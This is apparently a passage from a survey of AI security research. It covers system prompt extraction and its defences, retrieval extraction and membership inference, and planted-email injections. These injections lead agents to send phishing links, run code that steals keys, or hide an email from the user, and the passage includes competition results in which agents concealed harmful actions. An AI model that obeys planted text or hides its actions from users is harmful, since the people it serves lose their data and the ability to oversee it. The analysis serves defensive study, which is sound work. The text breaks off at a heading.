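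It is also unclear how far attention drift causes the leak. A model that is about to comply with a request would attend to that request, so low attention to the defensive instruction could be a symptom rather than a cause. The best test is to change the attention and see whether the leaks stop, which is roughly what the researchers' defence does.

### Protection and usability

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from 50 realistic system prompts and used it to test seven existing defences of three types. They collected 200 attack queries for each model and wrote about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt.

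Four of the defences add text to the prompt, such as a decoy or a rule limiting how much the model may quote. They barely affect normal use, but they give little protection against newer attacks. PromptKeeper instead checks the model's output and regenerates any reply that looks statistically unusual for the task. Real applications get varied questions and give varied answers, so PromptKeeper often mistakes a normal reply for a leak.

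PromptObfuscation and SysVec replace the readable prompt with learned numbers that should make the model behave the same way. This leaves no text for the model to repeat. But the numbers capture only the behaviour that appears in the training examples, and those examples miss some of the rules in a complicated prompt.

AREA, the researchers' own defence, keeps the original prompt and its defensive instruction. After the instruction it inserts a soft prompt, which is a short run of trainable vectors (eight by default) that take the place of word embeddings. Training adjusts only these vectors, s, to minimise

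λ_t L_t(s) + λ_b L_b(s) + λ_u L_u(s)

The first term rewards attention to the defensive instruction at the start of the reply. The second rewards a fixed refusal phrase when the query is an attack. The third penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary questions. The weights λ determine how much each term counts.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with all scores from 1 to 10:

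| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness of replies (higher is better) | Consistency with undefended replies (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction only | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

AREA gives up a little protection and keeps most of the usefulness. Yang and colleagues rank the defences by the harmonic mean of protection and usability, and AREA comes first for all three models. They acknowledge that this ranking assumes a developer cares equally about both. A developer with an especially sensitive prompt might prefer SysVec, though moving the sensitive part out of the prompt would usually be better than either defence.

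The results offer some support for the attention drift account, but they aren't a clean test of it. Leakage rose when the researchers removed the term that rewards attention, and rose slightly more when they removed the term that trains the model to refuse. AREA may therefore reduce leakage at least as much through ordinary refusal training as through redirecting attention.

When attackers designed their queries with knowledge of AREA, the leakage score stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 for an undefended model. The researchers then had an AI attacker revise its queries for 90 rounds and kept those that produced the text closest to the real prompt. Semantic similarity rose to about 0.67, roughly what a plain defensive instruction had allowed in the main tests, although the replies mostly paraphrased the prompt. This is a pessimistic estimate, because a real attacker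 could not select queries this way without already having the prompt.

The method is also limited in deployment. Each prompt needs its own training run, which took about nine minutes on one high-end processor, and the run requires access to the model's internals. A platform that hosts the model has this access, but small companies that rent a model through an API normally don't, and the prompts that leak often belong to them.

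### Should developers treat the prompt as a secret?

OWASP tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. Many developers still instruct the model to keep the prompt confidential, so they either disagree or at least hope it will stay secret. Yang and colleagues describe system prompts as a critical form of intellectual property.

OWASP's position depends partly on the claim that models can't reliably protect a prompt. The evidence is strong, since most of the applications that Yang and colleagues tested leaked their prompts and most of Serpa and colleagues' models revealed the code. AREA could make leaks rarer, but its designers don't claim that it guarantees protection.

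OWASP also argues that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the application, even if they never see the wording. This is true of rules that users run into often, such as a refusal to discuss competitors or a fixed format for answers. It is much less true of a rule that applies once in ten thousand conversations, or of the exact arguments that a tool accepts, and nobody can infer a random password from an agent's behaviour.

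OWASP's most important claim is that the real risk lies in storing credentials in the system prompt or relying on it to enforce permissions, not in disclosure itself. In its example, a bank's prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank's own software enforces the limit, a customer who reads the prompt learns only the amount. But if only the model enforces it, a customer might persuade the model to exceed it without ever reading the prompt. The same reasoning applies to the internal defence rules in the table above, which help an attacker most when no other control backs them up.

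This is a good argument about security, but it leaves out commercial value. Every leaked prompt in Yang and colleagues' study contained the application's working instructions. When an application is little more than a prompt on a widely available model, a competitor could paste the text into the same model and have something close to the product. The developer would lose out even if the prompt contained no credentials and controlled no permissions. The size of that loss is an open question. Yang and colleagues did not test whether the extracted prompts help anyone build a working copy, and list this as future work.

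A system prompt can be valuable, so developers have good reason to make it harder to copy. But it is a poor place to keep secrets, and they should design the application assuming that someone will eventually read it.

#### The Claude Fable prompts

Anthropic's Claude Fable models show how much of a prompt a company can publish, and how much it may still hold back. Anthropic announced in August 2024 that it would publish the system prompts of its consumer applications, as Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported. In 2026 a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator repeatedly posted much longer texts, which he presented as the full prompts:

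| Model | Date | Length of the reported leak | Length of the prompt Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | about 120,000 characters | not given in the reports |
| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | over 275,000 characters | about 27,000 characters |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 953,659 characters | 31,881 characters |

The Fable 5 system prompt leaked within about a day of the model's release, according to AlphaSignal's *Claude Fable 5 Prompt Leak Is a User Manual for Long-Running Agents*. It had 1,585 lines, many of them on tools, files, search and memory. The Fable 5.1 prompt leaked within hours. It included the copyright rules, the memory system and technical descriptions of 46 tools, according to 凤凰网's *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026), a Chinese news report. Pliny mocked the official version as the tip of the iceberg, about 10% of the total.

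The percentage is roughly right, but Anthropic's *System prompts* page describes the published text as one version of the core prompt rather than as the complete prompt. Anthropic uses this version in some chats with web search turned off, and chats with more tools need more instructions.

The November comparison is less informative because the leaked and published texts come from different products. 凤凰网's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026) reports that Pliny got the Fable 5.2 text from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that descriptions of 128 tools take up about 330,000 of its characters. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these releases on his weblog, notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for Claude Code. The published text, about 3% as long as the leaked one, belongs to the consumer applications. For the same reason, the growth from 120,000 characters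 to 953,659 does not show that any one prompt became eight times longer.

Outsiders can't fully verify any of these texts, but they can partly check them against the published prompts, since a genuine extract from the same product should contain much the same wording.

Leaked prompts can also be useful to outsiders, such as competitors. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the Fable 5.0 and 5.1 prompts and inferred product decisions from the differences. For example, the older prompt prohibited bullet points in reports unless someone asked for them, while the newer one allows lists where they make an answer clearer. This might interest a competitor, but much of the leaked text describes tools that Anthropic runs, and copying the description doesn't provide the tools themselves. Such leaks therefore probably harm Anthropic less, relative to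 the whole product, than a leaked prompt harms someone whose application consists of the prompt.

#### The McKinsey database

An attacker can obtain a system prompt without persuading the model to reveal it. In February 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, in under two hours. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026), which relies on an account from the security company CodeWall, reports that the agent used ordinary SQL injection through parts of the system that required no login. The breach exposed 95 system prompts, 46.5 million chat messages and the credentials of 57,000 users.

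Neither instructions to the model nor AREA could have prevented this, because the prompts came directly from a database. The case also shows a limit of OWASP's advice to keep sensitive data in systems that the model does not access directly. Following that advice keeps the model from repeating a password, but those systems still need their own protection. The prompts exposed at McKinsey were also less sensitive than the messages and credentials exposed with them.

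#### Alibaba Cloud's error messages

Most research on prompt leakage assumes that the attacker is a user typing questions. Nayan and colleagues, for instance, exclude attacks that arrive through tools or retrieved documents. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud gave an example of a request that came through a tool.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool with an AI agent when some calls began returning a block of English text addressed to the agent instead of the usual error. The text asked for the computer's login name and public IP address, the agent's name and model, the address of the code repository, and the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools. The developer's queries required none of this information.

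Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the messages came from its own systems. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. It remains unexplained why the developer could produce the message with a single request, but only if it carried the tool's exact identifier, while another forum user could not reproduce it at all.

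The developer supplied nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud has not disclosed whether it received any data. The incident is therefore an attempted extraction by indirect prompt injection, with no known leak. It weakens the assumption that only a hostile user would try to obtain an agent's instructions, because the request came from an established provider, over a connection with a valid certificate, and through the same channel as the results the agent needed.

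## Exposure through retrieved documents

A document store can hold far more private material than a system prompt, and each question brings a different part of it into the context. Retrieval can expose private passages, or details about them, to people who should not see them. It can also expose the model to passages that an attacker planted to influence its answers or actions.

### How retrieval works

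*From Association to Causation* (2026) describes a document store that holds 471 files of laws, internal reports, books and academic papers. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into chunks of 4,096 characters and converts each chunk into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Neighbouring chunks overlap by 512 characters, so a sentence that falls on a boundary usually appears whole in one of them.

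When an employee asks the office assistant a question, four things happen:

1. The model writes a search query, which may not keep the employee's wording. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, give the example of a detailed description of symptoms that an agent shortens to "headache".
2. The retriever ranks the stored passages by how close their embeddings are to the query's.
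3. The retriever keeps the top few, a number that engineers call K. Some systems also drop any passage below a minimum similarity.
4. The harness adds these passages to the context, often with their file names, and the model writes its answer.

This process can give away four things:

| What leaks | How it leaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The query | The agent sends it to an outside search service | A web search includes a customer's card number |
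| A document's existence | Answers are more specific when the document is in the store | The assistant knows a detail that appears in only one contract |
| A document's name or source | The answer cites it | The list of sources includes "Redundancy plan, draft 3" |
| The passage itself | The model quotes or paraphrases it | The assistant recites the contract's price clause |

Microsoft treats the web search query itself as a risk. A setting for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software, blocks web searches when a prompt contains sensitive information such as a card or passport number.

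Documents can also leak without an attacker if they end up in the wrong index. In the experiment reported in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026), the index contained a few internal documents from the author's institution, probably left over from an earlier study. These documents affected five of the 24 test questions, and several answers cited them. The retriever was working correctly, because it ranks whatever the index holds.

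### How much of a store can an attacker recover?

In a knowledge extraction attack, an attacker tries to copy a document store by asking many questions. Zeng and colleagues (2024) used fixed questions, which often retrieved the same passages. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) used queries that adapt to what the attacker has already extracted. These and later studies used different models, documents and scores, so *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions.

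Their benchmark scores retrieval separately from what the model then writes. Let R_t be the set of passages that query t retrieves and D* the documents the attacker wants. The retrieval score over T queries is

|(R₁ ∪ … ∪ R_T) ∩ D*| / (|R₁| + … + |R_T|)

or in words, the number of different target documents retrieved, divided by the total number of retrievals. The best attack scored 61%, so about six in ten retrievals produced something new. This does not mean that the attacker obtained 61% of the store. The score also fell sharply when the attacker's embedding model differed from the target's.

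In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) directly measured the share of the document store that an attacker could extract. They attacked five test systems, each with 1,000 documents, without using any knowledge of the target's search or language model. In every message, they asked the model to copy out the passages it had retrieved. They then repeated the tests with a guard model that read each prompt and reply and could block either.

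| Documents | Queries allowed | Share recovered | Share recovered with guard model | Queries blocked by guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical texts | 2,000 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Wikipedia passages | 2,000 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Neural Bridge dataset | 2,000 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| COVID-19 research | 1,000 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Scientific papers | 1,000 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

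The guard model gave little protection because the attacker lost only one attempt when a query was blocked. The researchers also ran two earlier attacks on the same unguarded systems, and these mostly recovered between 42% and 84%.

These figures probably overstate the danger to a large company. A document counted as recovered if the copy scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L F1, which penalises both missing and extra words, so a "recovered" document could still have large gaps. The language models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

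The size of the store also affects how many queries an attacker needs. In the fastest case, the attacker recovered half of the 1,000 documents in 208 queries, or about 2.4 new documents per query. At that rate, recovering half of a store of 100,000 would take more than 20,000 queries, which a request limit could make slow and conspicuous.

Before any search runs, an agent must choose which tool to call and what query to write. Either choice could hinder an attacker, because carefully varied questions may go to the wrong tool or be reduced to the same keyword. Zang and colleagues tested whether this protects the documents, using six datasets and requests that resembled ordinary tasks. They recovered 74% of the records on average when the attacker knew roughly what the agent's other tools did, and 66% when the attacker did not. The attack also worked on GPTs, Coze and Dify, three commercial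 platforms for building agents.

Zang and colleagues excluded attacks that bypass authorisation, so the agent had permission to use all of this material in its answers. The harm comes from collecting many answers. For example, the operator of a medical agent may be happy for a patient to learn what a guideline recommends for a cough, but not for a competitor to gather enough answers to rebuild the whole library.

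### Inferring that a document exists

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a copy of a document tries to find out only whether a company has it too. For example, a supplier with a copy of a rival's price list could try to find out whether the office assistant's company has seen it. If the document is a person's medical record, its presence in a clinic's document store may reveal that the person is a patient there.

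*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that the attack works because a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when its store contains the relevant document. Nguyen, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) on three collections of scientific and medical papers, each with 1,000 documents in the store and 1,000 outside it. They asked five questions about each document and checked whether the answers contained claims that the document supports.

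The AUC is the probability that a random document from the store gets a higher score than a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. The reported AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991 across 12 combinations of model and collection.

A high AUC can be of little use when few of the candidate documents are in the store. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the absent documents, the attack detected between 31% and 91% of those present. If an attacker tests 1,000 documents and the company has only one of them, then even at the 91% detection rate the attacker should expect about ten false alarms and probably one correct hit. The method is therefore much better for confirming a specific suspicion than for searching for something interesting.

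The search also has to return the target document if the collection contains it. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that internal manuals and compliance guidelines are often harder targets, because several documents may contain the same information.

### A single planted email

In the inward direction, the attacker writes the retrieved passage. It may contain instructions (an indirect prompt injection) or only false information. Kim and colleagues treat these as separate attacks and give false values for financial parameters as an example of the second. An email to the office assistant's company could falsely state that a supplier has a new bank account.

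An attacker who plants text for an agent to retrieve can also make the agent leak data. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability that let an attacker extract private data with a planted email, without any action by the user.

A planted passage can affect an agent only if the search returns it. Most earlier experiments skipped this step by putting the hostile text straight into the context. When Chang and colleagues planted ordinary injection text in 11 public document collections, it never reached the top five results for natural questions, but text they had tuned to a particular question usually did.

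A planted passage enters the top K results when fewer than K genuine passages are more similar to the query. Because it competes only with the best matches, a large store offers little protection against planting, though it can slow down extraction. The attack worked about as well against 5.4 million documents as against 36,000, but it was harder when the store already held several passages very close to the query.

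#### Design and results

The researchers then tested complete agents on a mailbox from the collapsed energy company Enron, whose emails are a standard research dataset. They generated ten questions the mailbox's owner might ask and planted one email for each. They ran each test five times, so every percentage below is based on about 50 trials.

The single agent could search and send email, read the contact list and run Python code. In the multi-agent system, a coordinator delegated this work to specialised agents. Both systems ran on either GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

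| System | Outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Gives the answer that the attacker chose | 16% | 4% |
| Single agent | Includes a phishing link in an email it sends | 84% | 74% |
| Single agent | Includes instructions that would spread the attack to the recipient's agent | 18% | 64% |
| Single agent | Emails a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Single agent | Runs code that steals login keys | 2% | 22% |
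| Multi-agent | Runs code that steals login keys | 80% | 36% |

These results are for the version of the email that most closely matched the query. It reached the top five in at least 98% of trials, so nearly all the variation comes from what the agents did after retrieval. Chang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is less likely to act on text that looks openly harmful, such as a suspicious script, than to complete routine email tasks.

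The jump from 2% to 80% is the most striking result. The researchers say it happens because the agent that runs the code receives it from a trusted teammate and never sees the planted email. This is plausible, but they also changed the planted text for the multi-agent system, so the architecture may not account for the whole difference.

The attacker had important advantages. The researchers tuned each email to a known question, although rewording the question lowered retrieval by less than 10% in most collections. They also had access to the target's embedding model. In one test without that access, text tuned on a small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time against OpenAI's embeddings. The researchers did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results.

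GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so the success rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave. The retrieval finding is likely to hold for longer, because ranking depends mainly on the embedding model.

### When the assistant cites a confidential file

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant when the company's lease ends. The assistant gives the correct date from the staff handbook and lists two sources: the handbook and a confidential file called "Office closure plan". The answer includes none of the plan's contents. Is this a breach?

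When an AI assistant cites a confidential file, the exposure depends mainly on whether the employee may open that file. If they may, the assistant has revealed nothing they could not have found by browsing. Microsoft has designed Copilot on this basis. A company can stop Copilot from reading files labelled "Highly Confidential", but those files can still appear in its citations. Because Copilot runs each request with the user's own permissions, users should see only the names of files they could already open.

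If the employee is not allowed to open the file, the citation breaches confidentiality, and how seriously depends on the title. "Minutes, March" reveals very little, while "Office closure plan" may reveal the most important fact in the file. Without an attacker, the breach is an error rather than a partial compromise, but someone who noticed it could ask more questions to bring up other titles.

A harmless citation can also become a breach later if the assistant copies its list of sources into a reply to a supplier. The supplier then sees the cited document's title without anyone having checked their permissions.

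A bug in Copilot shows that a rule based on confidentiality labels can fail while access permissions still hold. Customers reported in January 2026 that Copilot Chat was using emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their confidential labels, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. On that account, Copilot could repeat a user's confidential emails to that user but not to a colleague.

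### Permission checks and instructions to the model

A developer can filter forbidden passages out of the search or tell the model not to mention them. These work very differently. Let D be the whole store and D_u the documents that user u may read. If the software applies the filter before it ranks the passages, then for any query q, apart from random variation,

answer(q, D) = answer(q, D_u)

so the forbidden documents have no effect on the answer. No rewording of the question can extract them, and membership inference fails too, because the answer is the same whether or not they exist. If the software instead ranks everything first and removes forbidden passages afterwards, an unusually short list of results can reveal that something relevant is there.

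An instruction not to reveal a retrieved passage leaves the passage in the context and relies on the model to withhold it every time. Qi and colleagues found that telling the model not to reveal private information reduced leaks from most attacks but was less effective against one that asked ordinary-looking questions.

Telling the model to summarise passages instead of repeating them cut one attack's score for copied text from 99% to 13% on a collection of Vietnamese medical questions and answers. The retrieval score barely changed, from 39.5% to 41%, so private text was still reaching the context. A summary of a medical record can disclose a diagnosis just as a quotation can.

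Filtering is the better protection for a document that the user is not allowed to read, provided that the permissions are correct. It does not stop a user from gradually copying a store whose documents they are allowed to read one at a time. It also does not block a planted email, because employees are allowed to read their own inboxes and the email therefore passes the permission check.

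## Misuse of a single tool

Single-tool misuse occurs when an attacker gets an AI agent to do harm with one tool that it is authorised to use. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break into a system, because the agent already has the access. For example, a planted email can pass every permission check and still cause harm by influencing how the agent uses the tool after reading it.

### The confused deputy

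This problem long predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form computers can run, on a commercial system shared by many customers. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it, even though the customer had no permission to change that file.

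The compiler was a deputy because it worked for the customer with the company's authority, and it was confused because it could not determine which authority applied to which file. The office assistant is in a similar position because it can send email from an employee's account, which an outsider can't do. The mail server will accept the message as a valid request from an authorised program.

An agent is easier to confuse than Hardy's compiler because any sentence in its context might work as a request, whereas the customer could mislead the compiler only through a file name. Hardy's remedy was to make customers hand over a permission with the file name, so that the compiler would use their authority for that file. This is hard to copy in an agent because a tool call does not record which text prompted it. Qu and colleagues propose that every action must trace back to an authenticated user's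 instruction, which would supply that record.

### Wrong tool, wrong arguments, wrong moment

An attacker can interfere with which tool the agent calls, what it puts in the call, or when it makes the call. With the office assistant, this could look as follows:

| What goes wrong | The employee's request | What the assistant does | What would reveal the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Summarise a supplier's message | Sends an email | The task required no email |
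| The arguments | Reply to the supplier | Sends the reply with a copy to a stranger | The list of recipients |
| The moment | Send the order once the finance director approves it | Sends the order before the director has approved it | The state of the approval |

Bad timing is the hardest to spot. The early order has the right recipient, text and attachment, and the employee would have wanted the same call an hour later. Someone reading the log of tool calls will find nothing wrong unless they also know when the director gave approval. The categories can overlap, for example when the assistant emails the finance handbook to a stranger during a task that only called for a summary.

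Agents also make these mistakes without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, and in 3.0% when given OpenAI's default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Because of these ordinary errors, a test of single-tool misuse has to show that the planted text caused the harmful call. One way is to specify the exact call in advance and count an attack as successful only if the agent makes it.

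### The Gray Swan competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition that used this approach. The security company Gray Swan ran it with government AI institutes from the UK and the US and with several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

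The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent called specialised tools, such as those for shopping, healthcare or finance. In 15, it worked on software, and in the other eight, it operated a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

Each scenario started mid-conversation, just before the agent read outside content. The participant controlled a fixed part of that content, such as the body of one email. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could make several tool calls. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's task so that they would not look out of place.

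#### Harm and concealment

The competition used up to two checks to judge an attack. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and the attack had to score above 7 on each. One criterion was always that the reply gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. The organisers used both checks in 32 scenarios, only the action check in seven, and only the reply check in two.

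In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a critical contract deadline and a fake marketing email from the attacker. When the attack succeeds, the assistant marks the deadline message as read and leaves it out of its summary. The summary looks normal, so the user may miss the deadline. The misuse is a single tool call that is easy to reverse, but the user has no reason to look for it. Most agent products keep a record of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

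Because of the concealment requirement, the published success rates leave out attacks that did the harm but showed in the reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply hid this in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Dividing the published rates by the concealment rates gives similar estimates for three Claude models:

| Model | Published success rate | Share of harmful actions concealed | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
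|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | 2.1% |

The estimates are approximate because some scenarios used only one of the two checks. Still, they suggest that much of Opus 4.5's advantage over Haiku 4.5 came from what it told the user. Haiku's published rate is 2.6 times Opus's, but its estimated rate of harmful actions is only about 1.5 times Opus's. What the agent tells the user helps when the user can undo the action, as with the email marked as read, but helps much less when the agent has already sent a confidential file to a stranger.

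#### Success rates

Every model sometimes failed, with published failure rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 of the 41 scenarios because the organisers left out a four-scenario trial round.

About 3% of all attempts succeeded, including experiments that participants abandoned in the total. Participants could see the agent's response before they asked for a verdict, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts for judging. About 13% of these submissions succeeded.

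A low success rate per attempt did not keep an agent safe from persistent attackers. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, roughly 320 per scenario, and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. They succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

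Attacks succeeded most often against specialised tools (4.8%), followed by computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%). Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they used transcripts from real coding agents, which may resemble the models' safety training. If so, less realistic scenarios may partly explain the higher rates in the other two settings.

More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was weak and not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The competition included only 13 models, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

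The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but no attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. Many attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so an individual success involves some luck. The competition tested each attack only once per model.

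Anthropic proposed the competition and commented on its design, and its models performed best. Gray Swan ran the event and gave the models random names, which makes favouritism by participants unlikely. The scenarios could still have suited some developers' training better than others'.

#### Why the rates are an upper bound

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. Before writing their text, participants saw the whole conversation, the tools the agent had already used, and the exact tool call they had to trigger, including its arguments. A real attacker who wanted to hide the deadline email would first have to learn that it existed and how the system identified it. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off filters that many real products use.

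However, the bound holds only for attackers of similar skill, and better attackers exist. OpenAI built a copy of the competition and used it to test GPT-Red, its automated attacker, against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. These are percentages of scenarios, so they can't be compared with the 0.5% to 8.5% range, which is a percentage of attempts. But they show that the humans missed many weaknesses.

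The rates also provide little evidence about longer attacks. Participants could start over but could not reply to the agent within the same conversation, and the researchers note that multi-step attacks have had some success elsewhere.

### Current models

Gray Swan has continued to run these competitions. It collects attacks that worked against several models into a benchmark, and developers report their models' results on it in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its later card for Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. The last column gives the probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

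| Model | Attacks in benchmark | Safeguards during the test | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | None added | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | None added | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 1,130 | Public service, possibly with safeguards | not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | Public service, possibly with safeguards | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,804 | General filters, none specific to prompt injection | 0.1% | 1.0% |
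| Claude Opus 5 | 1,804 | General filters, none specific to prompt injection | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,804 | General filters, none specific to prompt injection | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,804 | Public service, possibly with safeguards | not given | 9.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | Safeguards enabled | not given | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | not given | not given | 27.0% |

These models date from 2026, but the figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. The benchmark is harder than the competition because it contains only attacks that have already worked against some model. Opus 4.5, for example, failed in 0.5% of attempts in the competition but in 2.5% when the researchers reran successful attacks.

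Opus 5's 15-attempt rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the two cards, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 20.0% to 27.0%. The benchmark had also grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and included newer attacks. The rates therefore depend on the attacks as well as the model, so the safest comparisons are between models in the same card.

Even those comparisons are flawed, because the Claude models ran without defences designed for prompt injection, while their rivals may have had them. This makes Anthropic's lead more impressive, since such defences would presumably only have helped the rivals. The GPT-6 Astra result includes OpenAI's safeguards, so it is closer to a measure of the product than of the model alone.

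#### With and without product safeguards

Anthropic separately reports how much its own product safeguards help. One safeguard uses probes to check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. A stronger setting, auto mode, also uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls.

The safeguards worked best in web browsing. In tests reported in the Opus 5 card, professional attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. They succeeded in 3.7% of attempts against the unprotected model and in none against the model with auto mode. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 2.6% and zero on a similar set of 110 environments. Attackers had developed the attacks in that set against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how well auto mode would resist someone who had studied it.

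Coding gives a much less comfortable picture. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, for models that reason before answering:

| Model | Older attacker | Older attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
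|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 2.1% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 2.4% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

In the same 40 scenarios, the same model failed in 3% of attempts against one attacker and 91% against the other. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the test scenarios, an advantage that few real attackers would have. Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a realistic threat. Still, the gap makes it difficult to treat any of the low rates above as a fixed property of a model.

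Anthropic's filter for cyberattacks, another safeguard, made matters worse. When it flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 that received a valid response. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted the rest, because the filter may have let only the weaker attacks reach it. Which model failed hardly matters to a customer, because the product includes both.

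Anthropic also had to correct some earlier figures after Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had allowed written reasoning before the answer. In computer-use tests without probes, the July card gave Opus 5 a rate of 0.39% without thinking. The corrected figure is 3.57%, about nine times as high. With thinking, the rate is 0.18%. The later tests also included the substitute model, so the correction may not explain the whole change. The earlier figures are unreliable for developers who switch reasoning off to save time or money.

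#### OpenAI's internal tests

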